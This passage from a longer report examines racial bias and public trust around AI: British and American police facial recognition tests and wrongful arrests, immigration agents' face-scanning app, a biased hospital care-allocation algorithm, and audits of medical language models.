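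Newer software can help, as Stewart Baker argued about facial recognition in general, but Black people in Britain benefit only once the police install it. Cognitec's products improved while the British police were using an old version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 per cent in a 2018 version to 0.5 per cent in one from 2024.

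### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. After the test came out, a group of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, said this was due more to luck than design. Their joint statement, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues), described the bias as built into the system and concerning.

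In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that facial recognition software had matched him with CCTV footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Choudhury had never been to Milton Keynes and offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Police still held him for almost ten hours. He said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

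Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied that the arrest was unlawful or involved racial profiling, and said its officers had compared the images themselves and thought they matched. If they did, the human check failed as well as the software. Choudhury put much of the blame on the officer, who he assumed had seen "a brown person with curly hair" and did not check further.

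A single case cannot prove that the software's bias caused the error, since the software also misidentifies White people. But this case fits two of the fears in the survey, because police arrested an innocent man and did so after a human check that was supposed to stop them from relying on the software. That check is central to the government's defence of the system, and the laboratory did not test it.

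The case also shows how one wrongful arrest can lead to another. Choudhury was in the database only because police had arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept his photograph. In 2026 they took another photograph, and he now fears more false matches. If police wrongly arrest members of one group more often, more innocent people from that group will be in the database, and even software with equal error rates across groups would put more of them at risk of a false match.

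Other cases may never have become public. Forces ran more than half a million searches of the database between 2018 and 2024, and nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. In the month Choudhury was arrested, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man its officers had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours after using facial recognition.

### Live cameras

For live facial recognition, police mount cameras on a van or a lamppost and load a watchlist of people they are looking for. The software compares each passing face with the list. If it finds a match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, and that the trial led to 173 arrests. London's Metropolitan Police planned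 to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

The best evidence on how these cameras perform on different groups comes from a study that Essex police commissioned from the University of Cambridge. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. The software recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It recognised Black participants significantly more often than others, and men more often than women.

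False matches were very rare. The software misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If errors were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but six people are too few to measure the difference in error rates.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the same technology on video of 401 participants walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55 on its own scale, the software recognised 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of White men. The Cambridge study found a gap in the same direction, but the laboratory could not rule out chance as the explanation for its own result. Some of the gap arose because more of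 the Black participants had come on the day when the cameras worked best.

At that threshold, the software gave seven false alerts about three people, none of them White. The National Physical Laboratory rated the system equitable at this setting because the difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant. But a difference based on only three people could hardly be significant, so the result shows that false alerts are rare, not that they affect all groups equally. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 50, the software gave false alerts about ten people, again none of them White, and the ethnic difference became significant.

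National police guidance suggests that live systems should give fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000 people, the laboratory would expect about one false alert per 375 Black women, which is above that limit. With a list of 1,800 people, it would expect about one per 3,750. Whether the system is fair to Black women therefore depends on the threshold and the length of the list, both of which police choose. The London and South Wales forces have used software from another company, NEC. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier laboratory test found it equitable at a suitable setting, with about one false match per 6,000 people for a list of 10,000. At that rate, a crowd the size of the one in Croydon would produce about 78 false alerts.

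Essex Police stopped using its cameras after receiving the Cambridge results. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* dates the last deployment before the pause to 26 August 2025. The force explains in *LFR understanding the results* (2026) that it waited for the laboratory's report, which arrived three months after the Cambridge one. It told Wilding and Booth that during the pause it had worked with the supplier to review the results and try to update the software, and had then sought further academic assessment. In March 2026 it said it had revised its procedures and was ready to start again. The force paused to fix the fault, whereas the police chiefs had responded to bias in the national database by going back to the biased setting.

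### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, challenged the Metropolitan Police in court after its cameras misidentified him. According to the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), he was near London Bridge in February 2024 when the software matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson says he now fears another mistake.

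The software's weakness with Black faces may have played no part in this error. Brothers often look alike, and a White man could be misidentified in the same way if his brother were on the watchlist. But if police put a larger share of one community on their watchlists, more innocent people in that community will resemble a relative on them.

Thompson brought the claim with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the police policy of September 2024 gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use live facial recognition and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim. It found that the policy sets clear limits on who can go on a watchlist and where cameras can operate, unlike the South Wales policy that the Court of Appeal had ruled against.

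The judges did not decide whether the cameras treat ethnic groups equally. Thompson and Carlo raised the risk to minority communities, but did not bring a separate discrimination claim or argue that the police had breached their legal duty to consider equality. The court was "not persuaded", on the arguments and evidence before it, that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful. It stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology. The ruling gives reason to doubt that London's officers can use the cameras wherever they like, but it is weak evidence about error rates.

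### False accusation and heavier policing

People from ethnic minorities might fear that police facial recognition will mistake them for someone else, or that it will work well and the police will use it mainly against their communities. The evidence for the first fear is strongest for retrospective searches. The laboratory found many more false matches for Black and Asian people at the settings the police probably used, and police have arrested an innocent Asian man after a false match. The evidence is weaker for live cameras because false alerts are so rare, but in both tests most of them were for Black people.

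The Cambridge study lends more support to the second fear. If wanted Black people are more likely to set off an alert than wanted White people, the police will catch a larger share of them, even if both groups commit the same crimes and use the same streets. One could reply that the police are right to stop people they are looking for, and that the remedy is to recognise White suspects better. That would make the system fairer, but it would not reduce stops for anyone. It also would not answer the objection that police choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to park the camera van.

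In its test of the national database, the National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people the police search for can affect who is falsely matched more than bias in the algorithm does. In London, police choose many camera sites by identifying hotspots from crime data and intelligence. The High Court accepted this as a proper basis for decisions, but crime records partly reflect where police have looked for crime before.

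Concern in the survey matches the laboratory's results fairly well across whole ethnic groups. Black and Asian people had similar false match rates, well above the rate for White people, and similar levels of concern, well above the public's. Comparing men and women would be more revealing, because at a threshold of 0.80 the software made about 25 times as many false matches for Black women as for Black men. If concern came from knowledge of these errors, Black women should be much more worried than Black men. If it came from experience of being stopped by the police, we might expect the reverse, since police stop far more men. The institute did not report results for Black men and women separately, and its sample of 198 Black respondents was too small to do so with much precision.

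The survey's respondents could not have based their answers on the laboratory's findings, because the interviews ended in November 2024 and the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The interviews began just as police chiefs were returning to the biased setting, which the public did not learn about for another year. The respondents' fear of false accusations turned out to be accurate, but the survey cannot show whether they had good reasons for it. Some may have known about errors in earlier systems or wrongful arrests in the United States, and others may have reasoned from how police had treated them or their families.

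The public also names accuracy more often than bias as a priority for regulating police facial recognition. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that 53 per cent of people named accuracy as a top factor, 35 per cent named officer training and 33 per cent named safeguards against bias. These demands overlap, because false matches are inaccuracies and, if they happen more often to Black people, also a form of bias.

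The regulator has pressed forces to check for both. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. But these audits mainly cover data protection, so a good result does not show that the software is unbiased. The regulator rated Essex's force higher for retrospective facial recognition than for live cameras, although the retrospective software that forces use to search the national database has the worse record of unequal error.

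Police are also trying a third way to use the technology. Big Brother Watch (2026) reported in November that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out handheld devices that scan a person's face in the street. A camera on a van scans everyone who walks past, but an officer with a handheld device chooses whom to scan. Even if the software made no mistakes, a Black man who expects officers to scan him more often than his White neighbours would still have reason to object.

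## Police facial recognition and wrongful arrests in the United States

In June 2019, Black Americans already trusted the police with facial recognition less than other Americans did, a year before the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit drew national attention to mistaken matches. The Pew Research Center asked more than 4,200 adults that month whether they trusted law enforcement agencies to use the technology responsibly. Security Today (2019) reports that 56 per cent of all adults trusted them at least somewhat. Axios' *How AI police surveillance treats people of color* (2019) puts the figure at 61 per cent for White adults and 43 per cent for Black adults.

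According to VentureBeat's *U.S. adults trust police with facial recognition more than tech companies*, Black respondents trusted technology and advertising companies with facial recognition more than White respondents did. This looks more like distrust of the police than fear of the technology itself, which would presumably apply in shops as well as in police stations.

Pew asked 10,260 adults more detailed questions in November 2021 and published the answers in 2022. The table gives percentages from both surveys.

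| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust police to use it responsibly (2019) | 43 | 56 | 61 |
| Police would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others (2021) | 48 | 37 | 18 |
| Police would definitely make more false arrests (2021) | 28 | 19 | 11 |
| It would make policing fairer (2021) | 22 | 40 | 36 |
| Scanning people at public protests is acceptable (2021) | 60 | 57 | 63 |

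Far more Black adults were certain that police would use facial recognition to watch minority neighbourhoods than were certain that it would lead to more false arrests. Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* found that 60 per cent of Black adults accepted scans of people at protests and 52 per cent accepted scans at the entrance to large events such as concerts, but only 26 per cent accepted scans of people walking down the street. Forty per cent of Black adults thought widespread police use would be good for society, 30 per cent thought it would be bad and the rest were unsure. Among all adults, 46 per cent thought it would be good and 27 per cent bad.

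The Hispanic figures are harder to interpret. In Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good* (2022), Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to say that each of six possible outcomes would definitely happen, including finding more missing people and solving crimes faster. Some of the gap on neighbourhood monitoring may therefore reflect a stronger belief that the technology works, or a greater readiness to choose "definitely".

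When Pew published these results, VentureBeat's *Some segments of the public support facial recognition use by police* noted that at least three wrongful arrests after false matches were publicly known, all of Black men. Most of the cases known today came to light later, so the two surveys cannot show whether concern rose as more cases became known.

### What the tests measured

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of racial bias in this field, tested software that classifies faces as male or female, which is different from the software police use to identify suspects. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran three commercial programs on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified roughly a third of the darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 per cent of the lighter-skinned men.

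*Gender Shades* tested programs that guess a person's sex from their face. These programs do not compare the face with a database, so they cannot return the wrong suspect. People often miss this distinction, as Capital B, a news organisation that serves Black Americans, did when it cited the study as evidence about police software. The study showed that large companies had sold products that worked badly on darker-skinned women without noticing or fixing the problem, but it could not show how often police searches return an innocent person.

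In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tested nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms on millions of official photographs. When checking whether two pictures showed the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, many algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for White faces. When the algorithms searched a database for a face, the gaps varied greatly, and some of the most accurate algorithms had very small ones.

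NIST still tests new algorithms as companies submit them. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia. The agency uses region of birth because it has no more detailed record of ethnicity. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that two in every 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match, then applies the same threshold to everyone else.

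With one algorithm, false matches were about 19 times as common for West African women as for Eastern European women, and about 200 times as common for East Asian women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. These ratios partly reflect the database, which holds about nine times as many East Asian women as West African women, giving an algorithm many more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. NIST also estimated how often each algorithm would confuse two people from the same group. The estimate for West African women was about 60 times the European figure with one algorithm and about 4 times with another.

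Better photographs would not remove these gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ between groups even when every picture is excellent, which can happen when too few members of a group appear in the training data. Poor photographs mainly cause the opposite error, in which the software misses someone who is in the database, as when an underexposed picture makes a dark-skinned man harder to find.

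### Whether better software solves the problem

Supporters of the technology can point to real improvement. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier of biometric systems, announced in August that its latest algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's search tests and in the top tier for fairness on false matches. The company was describing its own results, but Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* also reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very low differences between groups, although most algorithms still show some bias. NIST's summary is less favourable. It describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but finds that, with some exceptions, they still distribute their errors unevenly.

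If every police force bought one of those exceptions, the racial gap in the software's errors would be small. Innocent people would still appear in the results, because American police have traditionally searched without a threshold. Without one, the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. If the person sought is not in the database, every face returned is the wrong person, and the false positive identification rate is 100 per cent for every ethnic group. The people who examine the list must then reject every face on it to avoid a false match.

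The number of false matches in a group also depends on how often police search for its members. NIST illustrates this with an imaginary database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in the database compares her with 20,000 other women, so the chance of a false match is about 20 per cent. For a man it is 0.8 per cent. If police run 1,000 such searches for each sex, they should expect about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men. If they searched for men 25 times as often, they should expect about 200 for men as well, even though the software is far more accurate on men.

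The same arithmetic applies to race. Software with equal error rates across racial groups would not change whom police search for or whose photographs they hold, as in Britain.

Critics also object that NIST uses clear, well-lit pictures, while police may have only a blurred frame from a shop camera. The agency replies that its tests found large gaps in false matches even with good pictures. It accepts that bad pictures could widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers do not yet know which effect to expect.

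### The arrest of Robert Williams

The case that made the problem widely known began in October 2018, when a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a database for the face in a dim still from the shop's security video. The search returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb, as a possible match. Detroit police then showed a line-up of six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked him.

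The contractor's identification added almost nothing to the software's match, because she knew the thief only from the same video. Both matches rested on Williams's resemblance to the man in that video, so if the software was wrong, she was likely to be wrong too. But the police now had what looked like two separate pieces of evidence, and they obtained a warrant.

Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters. TechYes reports that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and that he spent 30 hours in detention. The prosecutor's office later apologised. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, called the image "woefully substandard" and argued that the police should have known it would produce an unreliable result. The police department blamed "sloppy investigative work".

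Both explanations can be true, and they point to different remedies. Fairer software might not have returned Williams as a match, but a detective could have cleared him by asking where he was that day, whatever the software returned. Detroit police made the same kind of mistake in at least two other cases. In July 2019, they arrested Michael Oliver, who is Black, although he had tattoos all over his arms and the suspect did not. In February 2023, long after the Williams case became public, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who is also Black, for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

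Detroit settled with Williams in 2024. According to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition altogether. Facial recognition searches in Detroit have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

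The ACLU's list contains no wrongful arrest by Detroit police after Woodruff's. The new rules may have helped, but the police also run a tenth as many searches as before, which would lead to fewer mistakes even under the old rules.

### The known cases

Yu and Wessler, who both work for the ACLU, list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Three more named cases bring the total to at least 17. One is Jalil Richardson, a Black man from North Carolina who, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘I Lost Everything’*, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Florida, a state he says he had never visited. Another is Jason Vernau, whose case is in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI. The third is Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing a detective in Kentucky. A March 2026 count by the Federation of American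 Scientists was lower.

At least nine of the 17 are Black, compared with about one in seven people in the US. Capital B reported in about 2023 that all seven people known at that time were Black. Several of the newer cases involve White people, including Robert Dillon and Kimberlee Williams.

Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes the same sequence as in Detroit. A sheriff's office employee ran a facial recognition search using grainy security pictures, and a restaurant worker then picked Dillon from a photo line-up. The police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, or that number plate cameras had not recorded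 Dillon's car near the restaurant. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) argues that the false match tainted the line-up. Yu and Wessler count at least seven arrests that followed tainted line-ups.

Florida's search system uses Idemia's algorithms, according to Biometric Update. The version Florida ran in 2024 was older than the one NIST ranked in 2026, so this case does not refute the company's test results. The wrongful arrest of a White man does show that the failure can happen without racial bias in the software. Biometric Update suggests that more cases like his could weaken the argument that the technology is biased. They would weaken it only if the list were a fair sample of all wrongful arrests, which it almost certainly isn't.

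### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Kimberlee Williams might easily never have learned why police arrested her. In 2019 and 2020, a woman withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts in Maryland. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator sent the woman's picture to an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name, though she lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The investigator told one police force that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how, and told two other forces only that someone had "recognized" the suspect.

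Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked alike and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, and her case became public only in 2026.

A Washington Post investigation listed in the AI Incident Database found in 2024 that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after facial recognition connected them to a crime, and that many never learned the software had been used because police seldom disclosed it. Most of those people may have been guilty. But an innocent person who doesn't know about the search has no reason to challenge it, and someone without a good alibi or a determined lawyer may plead guilty, or may not pursue the matter after the prosecutor drops the charges. The known wrongful arrests are those in which the person could prove their innocence, found out about the software, and told a lawyer or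 a reporter.

These filters could make the share of Black victims among known cases either too high or too low. Lawyers and journalists looking for racial bias may have found Black victims first. But people who cannot afford a lawyer are less likely to uncover a false match, and Black defendants are poorer on average.

No national body records how many searches police run for Black and White suspects, how many arrests follow and how many of the people arrested are innocent. Without these figures, researchers cannot say whether a search for a Black suspect is more likely to end in a wrongful arrest than a search for a White one. The tests give good reason to suspect that it is where police use an algorithm with a large gap in error rates between the two groups.

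### False arrests and watched neighbourhoods

The fear that facial recognition would lead police to arrest innocent people has come true, particularly for Black people. Pew asked a slightly different question, which was whether police would make *more* false arrests. Witnesses picked the wrong person from line-ups long before this software existed, and a search prevents a false arrest if it leads police to the real offender before a witness picks someone else. Nobody hears about those prevented arrests. The 17 cases show a new way to arrest the wrong person, but they cannot show whether the total number of false arrests has gone up or down.

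With colleagues, Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist and former acting police captain in Memphis, studied arrests overall and found in 2022 that police forces using facial recognition had larger gaps between Black and White arrest rates. The technology may have widened those gaps, but forces that buy it may also differ from others in ways the study could not fully measure. Johnson told Capital B that facial recognition was a very good tool for generating leads, and that the problem was police "blindly trusting AI".

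According to AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals*, Osorio spent more than two weeks in jail over a cheque fraud in Kentucky, and prosecutors dropped the case after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss his claim, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling would not have protected Robert Williams or Dillon, because in both cases the police also had a line-up. Detroit's rule is stricter on this point.

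There is less data on the more common fear, that police would use the technology to watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC* (El-Bawab and Alfonseca, 2022) describes Amnesty International research that found more cameras suitable for facial recognition in parts of New York with larger non-White populations. The cameras make it easier for police to run facial recognition searches there than elsewhere, but they don't prove that police do so. In New Orleans, where most residents are Black, police reportedly received live alerts from a private camera network despite a city law that restricted facial recognition to investigations of specific crimes. The AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems* links the alerts to dozens of arrests.

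The same source describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the system wrongly flagged women and Black, Latino and Asian customers more often than others. The case involves a retailer, not the police, so it does not confirm what Pew's respondents expected. But it shows what can happen when an organisation scans everyone who walks in, which is closer to the street scanning that most Black adults rejected than to a search after a crime.

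These examples make the fear of heavier surveillance reasonable, but they come from a few cities. Judging whether it is reasonable nationwide would require police to publish where they use the technology and whom they search for.

### Immigration agents

Since 2025, federal immigration agents have used facial recognition on people they stop in the street. The news site 404 Media reported in June 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a match. 404 Media later reported, citing an official document, that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep the pictures, including those of American citizens, for 15 years.

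Police rules generally treat a match as a lead, even if officers don't always follow them. ICE may give a match more weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" finding about a person's status and that agents could disregard a birth certificate. If his account is right, agents could detain a citizen carrying proof of citizenship because of a false match. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ICE's facial recognition app had returned two different wrong names for the same woman after agents detained her in Oregon.

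Pew's 2021 survey was about police use of facial recognition and took place more than three years before this app became public, so it is weak evidence of what Latino communities think of the app. Hispanic adults were already about twice as likely as White adults to feel certain that police would use facial recognition more heavily in minority neighbourhoods. People may fear the app's accuracy as well as its errors. A man without legal status may be most afraid that it will identify him correctly, while his daughter, a citizen, may be afraid that it will confuse her with someone else.

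Only the daughter's fear depends on the error rate. NIST's current results for database searches are little help in judging whether that fear is justified, because none of the four regions they cover is in Latin America.

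## Algorithms and AI in health care

Many American hospitals and insurers offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and quicker appointments. Places are limited, so they often use software to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used program gave places to White patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

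### How the algorithm chose patients

The researchers obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The program took a year of each patient's insurance records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs but not race, and predicted how much the patient's care would cost. The hospital automatically put forward the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted costs for extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

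The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, and used the cost of their care as a measure of need. Suppose two women both have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. One sees three specialists, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and misses appointments, so her care costs $9,000. The program gives the second woman a lower score, although she is just as ill and probably needs the nurse more.

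Black patients at the hospital cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have shown no bias. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

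Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost. Poorer patients find it harder to reach a clinic, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients who distrust doctors may seek less care. If the last reason is right, patients who avoided doctors after bad treatment got lower scores and therefore less help.

The study's researchers trained new programs on the same records and changed only the target. The share of Black patients among those ranked highest nearly doubled, from 14.1 per cent when the program predicted cost to 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The study also reports a larger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent of patients selected, which shows the size of the bias but is often misquoted as the effect of fixing the program. The researchers calculated it by replacing White patients just above the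 cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

The manufacturer found the same bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The study is strong evidence of unequal treatment, though it does not show how many patients became sicker because they missed out on a place.

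Patients could not have discovered this bias themselves, because nobody showed them their scores or told them who had been chosen instead. Most still know little about the software their doctors use. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 46 per cent of American adults were unsure whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, and only 16 per cent said one had.

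### Audits of medical language models

Doctors and patients now also use large language models, whose answers can be affected by anything in a patient's notes, including race. Researchers test for this with audit studies, in which they give a model the same case several times and change only a sign of ethnicity, such as a name or the word "Black". A consistent difference between the answers must come from that sign.

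*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest audits. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared once without describing the patient's background and 31 times with a different label each time, such as a race, an income level or a sexual orientation. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was labelled Black, and more likely to recommend advanced scans when the patient was labelled high-income.

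The algorithm Obermeyer studied gave Black patients too little care, whereas these models often recommended more intensive care for Black patients than for otherwise identical patients with no label. Unnecessary procedures are also harmful, but a Black woman who fears that AI will ignore her symptoms is worried about a different harm.

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) tested four AI models on ten psychiatric cases. Each case had three versions, which left out the patient's race, implied it or stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists compared the 120 answers. The models often proposed worse treatment when race was implied or stated, but their diagnoses hardly differed. For example, two models recommended medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when the case did not mention race,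 but left it out when the patient was African American.

The small gap in diagnosis is encouraging because human psychiatrists have a record of misdiagnosing minority patients. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens*, a review of research on online mental health care, reports that they have overdiagnosed psychotic disorders in Black patients and underdiagnosed mood disorders in Asian American and Hispanic patients. Models that learned from medical writing might have copied this pattern. Bouguettaya and colleagues saw little sign of it, though ten cases are too few to rule it out.

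*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models for Health Care–Related Tasks* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2025), another audit, found no reliable gap in the instructions four models wrote for HIV patients leaving hospital. The researchers changed only the patient's race or ethnicity and compared the tone, wording and reading difficulty of the results. One of the many comparisons showed a difference, but it disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. The audit didn't examine what treatment the models recommended, so its result is compatible with Omar's.

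In a 2025 review, Omar and colleagues found that 10 of 11 studies that tested medical language models for racial or ethnic bias reported some. The proportion may be lower once unpublished studies are counted, because journals tend to prefer studies that find something. Companies have also replaced most of the models tested, and the newer models may be more biased, less biased or not biased at all. The studies also don't measure what happens to patients, whose doctors can ignore a bad recommendation.

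### Does distrust come from ignorance?

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) tested whether people who know more about medical AI trust it more, as would be expected if distrust came from not understanding it. In a national survey of 2,039 American adults in June and July 2023, about 66 per cent had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58 per cent had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them.

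People who said they had faced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust their health system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66) and to protect them from harm caused by AI (0.57). Neither knowledge of AI nor health literacy, measured by how often people needed help with medical information, predicted trust.

Odds are the number of people who trust the system divided by the number who don't. If 40 out of 100 patients who have never faced discrimination trust their hospital to use AI responsibly, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.66 gives odds of 0.44 for otherwise similar patients who have faced discrimination, so about 31 out of 100 trust the hospital. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Given the survey's margin of error, the true odds ratio could be anywhere between 0.48 and 0.92, so the effect could be large or quite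 small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Nong and Platt's results are evidence against the charge of ignorance, but they are inconclusive. The survey measured knowledge of AI with a single true-or-false question, about whether AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. Someone who knew nothing about AI could guess the answer. People who answered correctly were slightly more trusting, though the difference could be due to chance. A longer test might find a real effect.

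General trust in the health system was by far the strongest predictor, with odds ratios of about 4. After Nong and Platt adjusted for general trust, discrimination and other differences, Black respondents were no less trusting than White respondents, and were slightly more likely to believe that their health system would protect them from harm by AI. However, discrimination may also lower general trust. Holding general trust constant removes that part of the effect, so the analysis may understate how much discrimination matters.

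The published results also do not separate racial discrimination from other kinds. Because the survey took place only once, it cannot show whether the distrust or the reported discrimination came first. A patient who already distrusts hospitals may be quicker to see a curt receptionist as prejudiced.

### Hope and worry about medical AI

Black and Asian Americans were both more hopeful and more worried than White Americans about AI in mental health care, according to *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* (Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers surveyed 500 adults in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The table gives some of the answers as percentages.

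| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make mental health care somewhat or much better | 60 | 61 | 47 |
| Very concerned that AI will make a wrong diagnosis | 64 | 52 | 42 |
| Would blame the hospital or clinic for an AI error | 48 | 32 | 22 |
| Would blame the government agency that approved the AI | 36 | 29 | 18 |

Black and Asian respondents were also more willing to blame the institutions that buy and approve the software, which fits distrust of institutions better than fear of machines. But there were only 66 Black and 25 Asian respondents, and the researchers tested many questions without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

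Another reason for hope is that AI might be less prejudiced than doctors. IT-Online reported an earlier survey of Americans who saw racial bias in medicine as a problem. Among White adults in this group, 54 per cent thought AI would reduce the bias and 12 per cent thought it would make it worse. Hispanic adults (50 against 19 per cent), English-speaking Asian adults (58 against 15 per cent) and Black adults were also more likely to expect an improvement. People can thus believe that medicine is racist and welcome AI for that reason, as Flanders and Nungsari suggested about distrust in general.

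Using patients' records to build AI raises a separate worry. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey completed by 199 of the 230 people enrolled. About 70 per cent trusted the health system to treat their medical information with respect, and 64 per cent were comfortable with its use in building AI tools. But 91 per cent wanted to be notified of such use, and 83 per cent thought they should be paid.

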